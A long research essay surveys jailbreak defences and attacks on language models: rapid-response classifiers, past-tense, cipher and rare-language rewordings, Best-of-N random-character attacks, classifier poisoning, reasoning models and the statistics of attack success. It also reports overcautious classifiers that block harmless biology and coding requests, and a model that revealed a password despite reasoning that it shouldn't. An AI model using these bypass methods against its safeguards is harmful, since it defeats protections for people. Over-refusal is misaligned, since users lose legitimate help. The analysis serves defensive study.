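A 15-fold cut protects much less than a 240-fold cut against someone who keeps trying. Suppose an attack originally worked half the time. After a 240-fold cut, it would work 0.2% of the time, and an attacker would have about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. After a 15-fold cut, it would work 3.3% of the time, and that chance would be 49%. The classifier would stop most casual use of a variant, but a persistent attacker would still have a good chance of success until the developer noticed the variant and retrained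 the classifier again.

Much of the method's success comes from the variants. When Peng and colleagues repeated the observed examples in training instead, attacks still worked 12% of the time on average across both kinds of test. With the full set of variants, the rate was about 1.3%.

They also tried pattern-matching rules, which block any prompt that contains certain sequences of characters. A language model wrote the rules and revised them until they blocked the known attacks and allowed a set of harmless prompts. After one example of each strategy, the rules cut the attacks' success rate more than 15-fold for the same strategies. On unseen variants they lost much more of their effect than the retrained classifier did, as one would expect of rules tied to a prompt's surface text.

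### What happens to harmless requests

The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than the original. However, the harmless prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap probably explains some of the good result.

WildChat also contains few of the prompts most likely to be wrongly blocked, because its compilers had filtered out inappropriate content. A classifier that has learned to block coded requests might block a harmless puzzle in Morse code, and testing on ordinary conversations would rarely reveal the mistake.

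Past-tense requests, which were not among the six strategies, show the problem more clearly. A developer could generate 1,000 variations of one successful past-tense question and probably train a classifier to block nearly all of them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion achieved much the same by training GPT-3.5 Turbo itself, but stopping every attack made the model refuse many more harmless requests. An input classifier could also block harmless history questions unless its training data included enough of them about dangerous subjects.

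### How new is an unseen variant?

For every variant in Peng and colleagues' test, the classifier already had an example of the original strategy. Lengthening a list of harmful examples barely changes the attack, and a prompt rewritten in a different code still looks nothing like normal English. The 15-fold reduction is therefore evidence only about attackers who adapt a known method, not those who invent a new one.

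*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a stricter design, which trains a detector on all types of jailbreak but one and tests it only on the missing type. When Kirch and colleagues left out attack types in a similar way, their probes often did worse than guessing. But those probes predicted whether an attack would succeed. That may be harder than recognising that a prompt is an attack, so a classifier that only recognises attacks could do better.

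Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a more realistic test. It used about 16,000 prompts from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and split them by date. Training a classifier on variants of the earlier prompts cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. The later prompts were whatever the testers tried next, rather than prompts designed to differ from the earlier ones by a set amount. But they came from the same red-teaming exercise, so many may have been reworked versions of earlier attempts.

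Anthropic also reports that training against one category of jailbreak can protect against entirely new ones, and it expects its system to become more robust as fixes accumulate. But it says some future attacks will probably get past them completely and require different defences.

### Someone has to notice the attack

Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise harmful answers, but only after users have received them. They used a judging model for this in their experiments and treated its verdicts as correct. Real judges, such as those Maple and colleagues used, miss some unsafe answers.

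A jailbreak can do far more harm before anyone notices it than while the developer is fixing it. Suppose it produces ten harmful answers a day and the developer needs three days to block it once someone notices. If someone notices after one day, it produces 40 harmful answers in total. If no one notices for 109 days, it produces 1,120, and blocking it immediately after that would have prevented only 30 of them.

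Shen and colleagues found a delay of that length for one group of templates, which began on Discord and took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Some of those involved had asked others not to post the templates publicly, to avoid detection. A simple rewording may be even harder to discover this way, because someone who thinks of it alone has no reason to share it.

Anthropic therefore looks for attacks in several ways. Slower, more powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards, and outside firms watch public forums and black markets. In 2025, the company paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work on most questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that someone would find such a method well before everyone else looking for one and keep it secret.

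That argument is more persuasive for universal jailbreaks than for a rewording that gets one answer. Anthropic concentrates its safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and assumes an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make one. If so, closing a jailbreak within days could still interrupt the project. Anthropic says its protection is weaker if a small amount of help is enough. Peng and colleagues likewise doubt that rapid response is sufficient when a single answer could cause great harm.

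Retraining on attackers' inputs creates another risk. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can use those inputs to corrupt the classifier.

### Filters can miss the same rewordings

A second safeguard adds most when it catches the requests that the first one misses. The input filter on OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview blocked 78% of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's present-tense requests on average, but only 27% of the past-tense ones. So the change of tense weakened the filter as well as the models' own refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't inspect the filter and didn't try to fit their wording to it.

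This overlap isn't surprising, because many input classifiers are language models trained on examples of harmful requests and can have the same gaps in their training data. Moving the safeguard outside the model makes it easier to update, but it may still generalise poorly to new wordings.

Older filters had other weaknesses too. In 2023, Shen and colleagues tested three on GPT-3.5. The best, OpenAI's moderation service, lowered the average success rate of jailbreak templates by only 9.1 percentage points.

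*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a broader approach from Anthropic's researchers. They write a list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution, and use it to generate synthetic training examples for a classifier. They vary the examples through data augmentation and add many harmless ones. A second classifier reads the model's answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

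An output classifier is especially useful against surface changes, because instructions for making a weapon look much the same whether the question was misspelt, in verse or in the past tense. To get past the classifier as well, an attacker has to disguise the answer, which usually makes it worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Claude Opus 4 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The model scored 74.2% on a test of advanced science without any disguise, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that disguised both question and answer. When nothing checks the answer, an attacker can put the question in the past tense without this loss of quality.

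### How the newer classifiers performed

In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found weaknesses in the original design, in which one classifier received only the request and the other only the answer. They replaced both with an exchange classifier, which receives the request and answer together. They then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, so that the exchange classifier only had to examine suspicious conversations.

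In the final version, the first check is a probe on the main model's own activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The probe takes almost no extra compute and also helps with shared blind spots. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, its scores agreed less closely with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining it with an external classifier worked better than using either alone. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a model can still represent the harm in a request that it fails to refuse.

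Red-teamers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about weapons. An attack counts as serious in the table if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
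| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

These counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. Testers found one serious attack in 198,000 attempts on the last system, and we would expect one or two if it were exactly as vulnerable as the one before it. Even the comparison with the original system is approximate, because the bounty rules and the questions changed between tests. The fall in computing cost is much clearer than any difference in vulnerability.

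Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Bounty participants found none for the previous version either, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Finding none in a bounty programme therefore doesn't show what the most skilled attackers could achieve.

OpenAI also screens conversations in stages. Cunningham and colleagues report that its first classifier only detects whether the content concerns biology, and content that does goes to a more compute-intensive check. Changing a request's tense or spelling should affect detection of its topic less than detection of the user's intent, though a heavily disguised request could still get past the first classifier.

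### How long a fix takes now

In 2025, Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to work for a while and tried to limit how long. It could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, though deploying it sometimes took days longer. It said it could often fix a problem in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, while attacks that required a new kind of defence could take weeks or months. It forecast that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

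Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Amazon researchers then got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

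The 99% figure applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gives none for variants. So the result is stronger evidence that a single patch worked than that a whole class of attacks was blocked. Anthropic also argues that the original bypass was minor, because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company says testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

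Developers also have to decide which reports deserve an urgent response. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and use. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating however simple it is, so a rewording that gets only widely available information from a model would have low priority.

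People can disagree about whether a method has broken the safeguards. When a hacker claimed to have obtained useful information on sensitive topics from Fable 5, the company told SecurityWeek that the posts didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help.

### The cost of blocking broadly

Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. That average includes many conversations that have nothing to do with weapons, so it is a poor guide to how often the system blocks a biology student. In Anthropic's 2025 test of rapid response, retraining raised the share of harmless advanced biology questions that the classifier blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought adding harmless biology examples would probably reduce these mistaken blocks.

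The new classifier for Fable 5 likewise flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set the original classifier to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary may still reach only low-risk material.

The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 initially blocked almost every question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts on which uses to allow, and retrained it. By August 7, about two months after the release, these changes had cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the classifier, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

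When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to a less capable Claude model, so the user may still get an answer. A mistaken block therefore does less harm to someone asking about a blood test, and a company can block more broadly while it improves the classifier. Passing requests on is safe only if the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help either.

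## Whether more capable and reasoning models refuse more reliably

Developers might need fewer changes to training and fewer external safeguards if models refused more reliably as they became more capable. A stronger model understands better what a user wants, so it may recognise a harmful request in any wording, which would close the gap in refusal rates between plain and reworded requests without special training. But a stronger model can also understand disguised requests that a weaker one couldn't, and the gap will widen if it doesn't refuse those too.

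Evidence for a widening gap comes mostly from codes and rare languages. Wei and colleagues' Base64 attack worked on GPT-4, but the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't decode the requests. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet answered more harmful requests in Li and colleagues' code than in plain English. When OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, the models resisted some requests in languages such as Guarani, apparently because they couldn't interpret them.

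Rewording harmful requests in the past tense is a better test of whether more capable models refuse more reliably. Even small chatbots understand the past tense, so the test doesn't rely on wording that only stronger models can understand. If better understanding leads to better refusals, these requests should succeed less often on stronger models.

### Larger models

In Vega and colleagues' tests with random typing errors and inserted characters, larger models tended to be safer than smaller ones from the same family, but there were exceptions. Phi 3 Small did somewhat better than Phi 3 Mini, while Phi 3 Medium, the largest of the three, did worse than both. The attacks succeeded 23.2 percentage points less often on Qwen 2 1.5B than on the 0.5B version, but the much larger 7B version showed a smaller improvement. Vega and colleagues suggest that differences in safety training data may explain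 some of this. They compared total attack success rates, so a larger model could look more robust just because it refuses more of the unaltered requests.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied size more systematically in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They used Pythia models with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia is an older open family trained consistently across sizes. Most of their tests used the models as classifiers, for instance to detect spam, because even tiny models can do this well. The attacks added a short string to the text, either random or found by a search such as GCG. Howe and colleagues counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, to avoid mistaking a lack of ability for a lack of robustness.

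Among models without safety training, larger ones resisted attacks better on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one less than a fiftieth of its size. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. Howe and colleagues also cite work in which filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour often worked better on larger models that accept longer prompts.

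In one of their tests that did involve refusals, harmful requests were sent to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, and the attacks succeeded less often with each increase in model size. These models had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones learned more from it. If so, more capable models still need safety training but benefit more from it.

### When attackers and defenders both spend more

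Howe and colleagues also gave the classifiers adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total, because each round used more.

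To compare the two sides, let *D* be the computation a developer spends on adversarial training and *A* the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. The results roughly follow

*A* = *cD*^*s*,

where *c* and *s* depend on the model and task. In the spam test, *s* was below 1 at every size. If *s* were 0.5, for example, a developer who doubled *D* would force the attacker to spend only 41% more. An attacker who also doubled their spending would therefore succeed more often than before.

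The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it, but this is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. The comparison also doesn't reflect that the developer trains the model once for all its users, while an attacker using this method must run a new search for every text.

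Larger models were better at extending their protection to attacks they hadn't trained on. The training attacks put the string at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues moved it to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When the string came at the start, no model was reliably protected. Gautam and colleagues found a similar limit when they moved biographical facts from before a question to after it. Howe and colleagues' attacks didn't reword the text itself, so their results are only indirect evidence about changes in tense or style.

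### Teaching a model to reason about a safety policy

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models to use that working to apply a written safety policy:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give the model prompts that raise safety questions, together with the relevant parts of the policy, and collect its reasoning and answers.
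3. Keep the good examples, delete the policy text from the prompts, and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
4. Use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with a scoring model that has access to the policy.

OpenAI gives two reasons to expect this method to work on unfamiliar requests. It teaches the model the rules directly instead of leaving it to infer them from examples, as ordinary safety training does. The model can also reason through a difficult request before answering. In OpenAI's example, o1 receives a request in a simple cipher, decodes it in its reasoning, identifies the request as a trick, consults the policy and refuses.

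Li and colleagues' experiments support part of this argument. When they made Llama3-8B write each coded request in plain English before answering, most of its refusals came back. Reasoning might also help with the weakness Qi and colleagues found in the first few words of an answer, because the model can consider the request before writing them.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies a version of deliberative alignment in which a strong teacher model writes the reasoning and a weaker model learns from it. Larger teachers handled the training prompts more safely, so capability seems to help a model apply a policy it can read. But the paper attributes unsafe behaviour in the trained models to the base model, which suggests that learning to reason about safety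 doesn't fully replace behaviour learned earlier.

### Early reasoning models and the past tense

OpenAI's first reasoning models did poorly at refusing harmful requests reworded in the past tense. The table shows how often Andriushchenko and Flammarion succeeded within twenty attempts, with GPT-4o for comparison. Each pair of figures gives the success rate as judged by GPT-4, then by Llama-3 70B.

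| Model | Plain request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% / 1% | 88% / 65% | 61% / 47% |
| o1-mini | 3% / 3% | 84% / 50% | 45% / 28% |
| o1-preview | 2% / 2% | 78% / 50% | 56% / 42% |

The reasoning models did slightly better than GPT-4o, and the percentages understate their advantage because their answers were often less useful to an attacker. For example, o1 sometimes gave general advice on how to write a harmful article instead of writing it. Even so, changing the tense of the requests got past most of their refusals, although an input filter blocked some of them.

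The summaries of the models' reasoning suggest why. The models often acknowledged that the request might be harmful, but then treated it as a historical question and answered it, sometimes in too much detail. They apparently misjudged how to respond to a danger they had noticed, so getting better at recognising harm wouldn't fix the problem. A clearer rule about historical questions might, and a written policy is a natural place to put one.

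People also jailbroke o1 in a public competition, where 6% of attempts to get harmful text succeeded, as did 5% of attempts with an image and 5% of attempts to get malicious code. For GPT-4o, OpenAI reports rates of about 3.5%, 4% and 6% respectively. These results show no clear advantage for o1, although OpenAI described the o1 family as its most robust on its hardest jailbreak tests. The competition rates can't establish whether o1 is more robust, because an average over all attempts depends on who takes part and what they try.

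### Whether reasoning helped later models

In its 2025 tests, OpenAI altered each of 60 harmful requests in about twenty ways. Rewording requests in the past tense consistently got GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't write out their reasoning, to comply, but it worked noticeably less often on o3, a reasoning model. Most of o3's failures involved Base64, rare languages or several attacks combined. These results are encouraging for deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to train the series o3 belongs to. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from reasoning itself, because the models differed in other ways too.

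Reasoning did not always make models refuse harmful requests. OpenAI normally tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched on, and both were still vulnerable to requests reworded in the past tense. A past-tense question also got o4-mini to explain how restaurant owners had fooled health inspectors and forged their records, a request that the other reasoning models refused.

Switching reasoning on and off in the same model gives a cleaner comparison. OpenAI told models to act as a mathematics tutor and not reveal the answer, then had a simulated student try to persuade them to reveal it. The Claude models did better with reasoning disabled. In another test, Opus 4 recognised in its reasoning that a user was trying to extract a password, concluded that it shouldn't reveal the password, and revealed it anyway. Neither test involved dangerous information.

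Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues, which suggests that giving models more computation while they answer can reliably improve robustness. Robustness could improve on average but not for past-tense questions, if the extra reasoning only makes the model more likely to treat a question as historical.

### What the GPT-6 models refuse by themselves

OpenAI's newer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests without the safeguards that normally surround the model. OpenAI used attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to write a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that would work on earlier GPT models. The table shows the share of these prompts for which each model withheld unsafe help.

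| Subject | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

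The increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is very large, but it exaggerates the improvement because the attackers wrote these prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI credits the gains to new robustness training, including adversarial training, and not to Astra's greater ability. Newer models also didn't always do better. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 Thinking on severe violence, worse on high-risk biology, and about the same on the rest.

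Comparing the three GPT-6 models gives better evidence about capability, because OpenAI used the same types of data and training for all of them. Astra, the most capable, did best in every category. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative, beat the still cheaper Luna on biology and moderate violence, but Luna did better on cyberattacks. Some of Luna's high scores may come from a general tendency to refuse. Similar safety training seems to work better on more capable models, as with the chat versions of Qwen2.5. However, OpenAI may have trained Astra for longer or on more examples.

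The protection also seems to extend beyond the attackers used in training. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. OpenAI gives only the combined scores, but even if every failure on high-risk biology came from that half, Astra would still have withstood 94.6% of those prompts. The same calculation gives a minimum of 83% for cyberattacks. OpenAI also reports improvement against attackers that adapt over several turns and were quite different from the ones in training. That test counts the model as safe only if it withstands every attempt.

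Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on biology without refusing many more harmless requests. On a separate set of biology prompts, it responded safely to 99.8% of the most serious requests, compared with 94.3% for Sol, and refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1% for Sol. DAT caused a much larger increase in these refusals in the small models that Hu and colleagues trained, though the tests used different harmless requests.

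OpenAI sorts the jailbreak results by subject, not by how the request was disguised, so they don't show how Astra handles harmful requests reworded in the past tense. An attacker model can use any trick that works, and changes of tense may be rare among its prompts. The scores are good evidence that a developer can train a capable model to resist strong automated attacks, but only indirect evidence about small changes in wording.

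### What the outside safeguards add

GPT-5.6 Sol shows why it matters to test the model separately from the finished product. OpenAI reported that its safeguards against cyberattacks blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. But the model by itself withstood 59% of the cyberattack jailbreaks, hardly more than GPT-5.5 Thinking's 57%. Anyone who tested only the finished product could have concluded that the model itself had learned to refuse far more reliably.

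For GPT-5.6, OpenAI concentrated on safeguards around the model, including classifiers that read its internal activity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company then put more work into Astra's own refusals.

The boundary between a model's own refusals and the safeguards around it is becoming less clear. When one of Astra's activation classifiers detects a possible problem, the system pauses the answer while another model checks it. If OpenAI considers an account high-risk, it can also switch Astra to a stricter refusal policy. That refusal comes from the model, but information from outside the conversation triggers it.

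SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that works on biological risks, also tested the whole system. It found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Astra alone had refused a larger share of OpenAI's biology jailbreaks, 97 to 98%, but the two tests used different requests. SecureBio has also noted that the answers it counts as non-refusals can vary a lot in how dangerous they are.

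Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak of the full system that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company says it has since added mitigations. The search had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary users can't see. OpenAI still expects any model of this kind to have some jailbreaks that work across many requests.

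### A comparison that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would give several models of different sizes the same safety training, then send each one the same harmful requests in plain English, the past tense, misspelt text and a cipher. It would also use harmless requests with the same structure to measure how well each model understands each form. All the models should face the same number of attempts, with outside safeguards switched off. The important result is how much more often reworded requests succeed than plain ones.

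If better understanding helps models refuse reworded requests, that difference should shrink with model size for every kind of rewording. It should instead grow for ciphers once a model can decode them, and change little for the past tense, if stronger models mainly become able to understand more kinds of disguised requests. Leaving one kind of rewording out of the safety training would show whether larger models extend their refusals to rewordings they weren't trained on or just learn the training examples better.

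Researchers could then repeat the test on the same models with reasoning switched off, limited to a short length, and allowed to run longer. They would also need to test a version trained to reason but never taught the safety policy, to tell whether any improvement came from reasoning or from learning the policy. Finally, they could switch the safeguards back on and count how many of the remaining failures they catch. Developers are best placed to run these tests because they can turn off their own safeguards and know which rewordings were in their training data.

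## What should count as closing the gap

Supporters of the four views could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a model had passed. The strictest standard is that the model never gives a harmful answer, however many times an attacker tries. A weaker one is that getting each harmful answer takes the attacker a lot of money, time or skill. The weakest is that the model rarely fails in ordinary use, including when someone rewords a request by accident.

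Sceptics tend to apply the strictest standard, because image researchers count a classifier as broken once a determined attacker succeeds. Supporters of adversarial training aim for the same standard, but only within the range of inputs they search. Fast blocking mainly makes attacks more work, since attackers have to replace a jailbreak that stops working within days. Wider training data is most likely to succeed in ordinary use.

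No test can show that a model meets the strictest standard. If 10,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.03%, which would mean about 300 successes in a million attempts. There is also a theoretical obstacle, because chatbots usually pick each word partly at random. Unless the software excludes unlikely words, every possible answer has at least a tiny probability.

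Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that attackers with no limits can typically get past any defence. They therefore consider unlimited attacks more useful for checking an evaluation than for modelling real threats. An unlimited attacker can give an image classifier a different picture altogether, so if a defence appears to survive, the test is flawed. This check is harder to apply to language models, because automated attacks often fail on them even without limits.

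### What 10,000 attempts can achieve

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured what an attacker can achieve with persistence and very little skill. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and used a program to scramble letters, change capitals at random and alter single characters. The program sent new variants of each request until the model gave a harmful answer or had received 10,000 variants. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers checked by hand every answer it flagged as harmful.

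The attack worked on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. When Hughes and colleagues asked once in plain words, Claude answered 0.6% of the requests and Gemini none. The attack also worked on 52% of requests to a small open model with circuit breakers. They report similar success against o1, a reasoning model, in the version of the paper published at NeurIPS in 2025, so reasoning didn't prevent the failure. Companies have since replaced all these commercial models.

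Repeating a request explains only part of the altered versions' success. With 500 attempts per request, they succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as the unaltered request on the three commercial models compared. Vega and colleagues had found that repetition accounted for much of the apparent effect of typing errors on Llama 3 8B, so the importance of repetition varies between models.

The successful prompts were also unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time across text, images and sound, and about 30% for text alone. The method seems to work mainly by exploiting randomness rather than by finding wordings that a model can't refuse. Someone who copied a successful prompt would often need several tries.

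GPT-4o did badly on the cost standard. A run of up to 100 attempts per request cost about $9 in total and worked on half the requests, or roughly 11 cents per success. Combining attacks can lower the cost further. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, placing many examples of harmful answers before the request cut the number of variants needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. A cost measured with one attack is therefore only an upper limit on what a well-informed attacker would pay.

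The amount of compute an attack needs doesn't reflect the risk of getting caught. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company could notice and filter a large number of very similar prompts. An attack that needs thousands of attempts may take little compute but be hard to carry out from an ordinary account.

### Forecasting success from fewer attempts

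For many of the models, the results roughly follow

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*),

where ASR is the attack success rate, *N* is the number of attempts per request, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. As *N* grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. A larger *b* means that it gets there faster.

Hughes and colleagues fitted this law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate after the full run. The predictions were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text and 4.6 across text, images and sound. They were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

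Two published figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet allow a rough calculation that Hughes and colleagues didn't make. The success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, so −log(ASR), using natural logarithms, fell from 0.89 to 0.25. This 3.6-fold fall for a 100-fold increase in attempts gives *b* = log 3.6 / log 100, or about 0.28. At a success rate of 90%, −log(ASR) is 0.105, and the law implies that reaching it would take about 220,000 attempts per request. A rate of 99% would take about a billion.

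### Why some requests hold out

The success rate rises this slowly because when one attempt fails, the next is more likely to fail too. Similarly, in the past-tense attack on GPT-4o, some requests succeeded immediately while others failed repeatedly.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show how these differences between requests produce the fitted law. Each request in the Best-of-N data had its own chance *p* of success per attempt, and its chance of failing every attempt shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. But when they averaged over all requests, the failure rate fell much more slowly, because a few requests with a tiny *p* kept failing long after the rest had succeeded.

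They prove that the law holds with exponent *b* when the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). With *b* at 0.28, the density is proportional to *p*^(−0.72), which rises steeply as *p* approaches zero. The same reasoning explains why the success rate for Llama 3 8B rose faster than the law predicts. The attack broke every request within the permitted number of attempts, so no very hard requests remained to slow the rise in the average.

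The exponent therefore depends on the list of requests as well as on the model. Some requests are hard to get past nearly every model. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts they took, most pairs of models had rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. A developer could make a model look more robust just by testing it on harder requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this explanation into a forecasting method. They assume that the chances of success across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and derive

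ASR ≈ 1 − *cN*^(−*α*),

where *c* and *α* come from the fitted distribution. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the better attack on one attempt can be the worse one on many. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random alterations did worse than a method called ADV-LLM on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

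Fitted to the same two figures for Claude, Feng and colleagues' formula predicts a 90% success rate at about 400,000 attempts, nearly twice the other estimate. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives a reason to distrust both estimates. In tests on small open models, the exponent kept rising with the number of attempts, so the success rate grew faster than a fixed exponent predicts. Biroli's alternative model, fitted on up to 100 attempts and extended to 10,000, typically estimated the share of unbroken requests to within a factor of about 1.2, while Feng and colleagues' formula was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

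Most of Biroli's tests added noise to the model's embeddings instead of altering the text, and the result may not hold for commercial models. If it does, 220,000 and 400,000 are both too high. Forecasts that extend the number of attempts tenfold have been fairly accurate, but those that extend it much further are little better than guesses.

### How judging errors add up

Every extra attempt also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 2% over 20 attempts and 63% over 1,000. Over 10,000 attempts it is practically certain, so a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on almost every request. Real errors are less evenly spread, because a judge is more likely to misread a strange answer than a plain refusal.

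Checking flagged answers by hand removes false alarms, but it can also lead to a smaller error, undercounting successful attacks. In the Best-of-N study, the program could stop trying a request after a false alarm. When a person then overruled the judge, the attack counted as a failure, although more attempts might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why the success rate seemed to level off for some models.

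The choice of judge can also change which attack looks strongest. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. They scored the results in three ways: by checking for stock refusal phrases, by using a trained classifier, and by having the language model Qwen3 rate how specific and convincing each answer was.

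| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Unaltered request sent 100 times (Llama 2 only) | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks by the phrase check and the least successful by Qwen3's grading. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 answers to translated requests and found that in 31 the model had just translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help an attacker.

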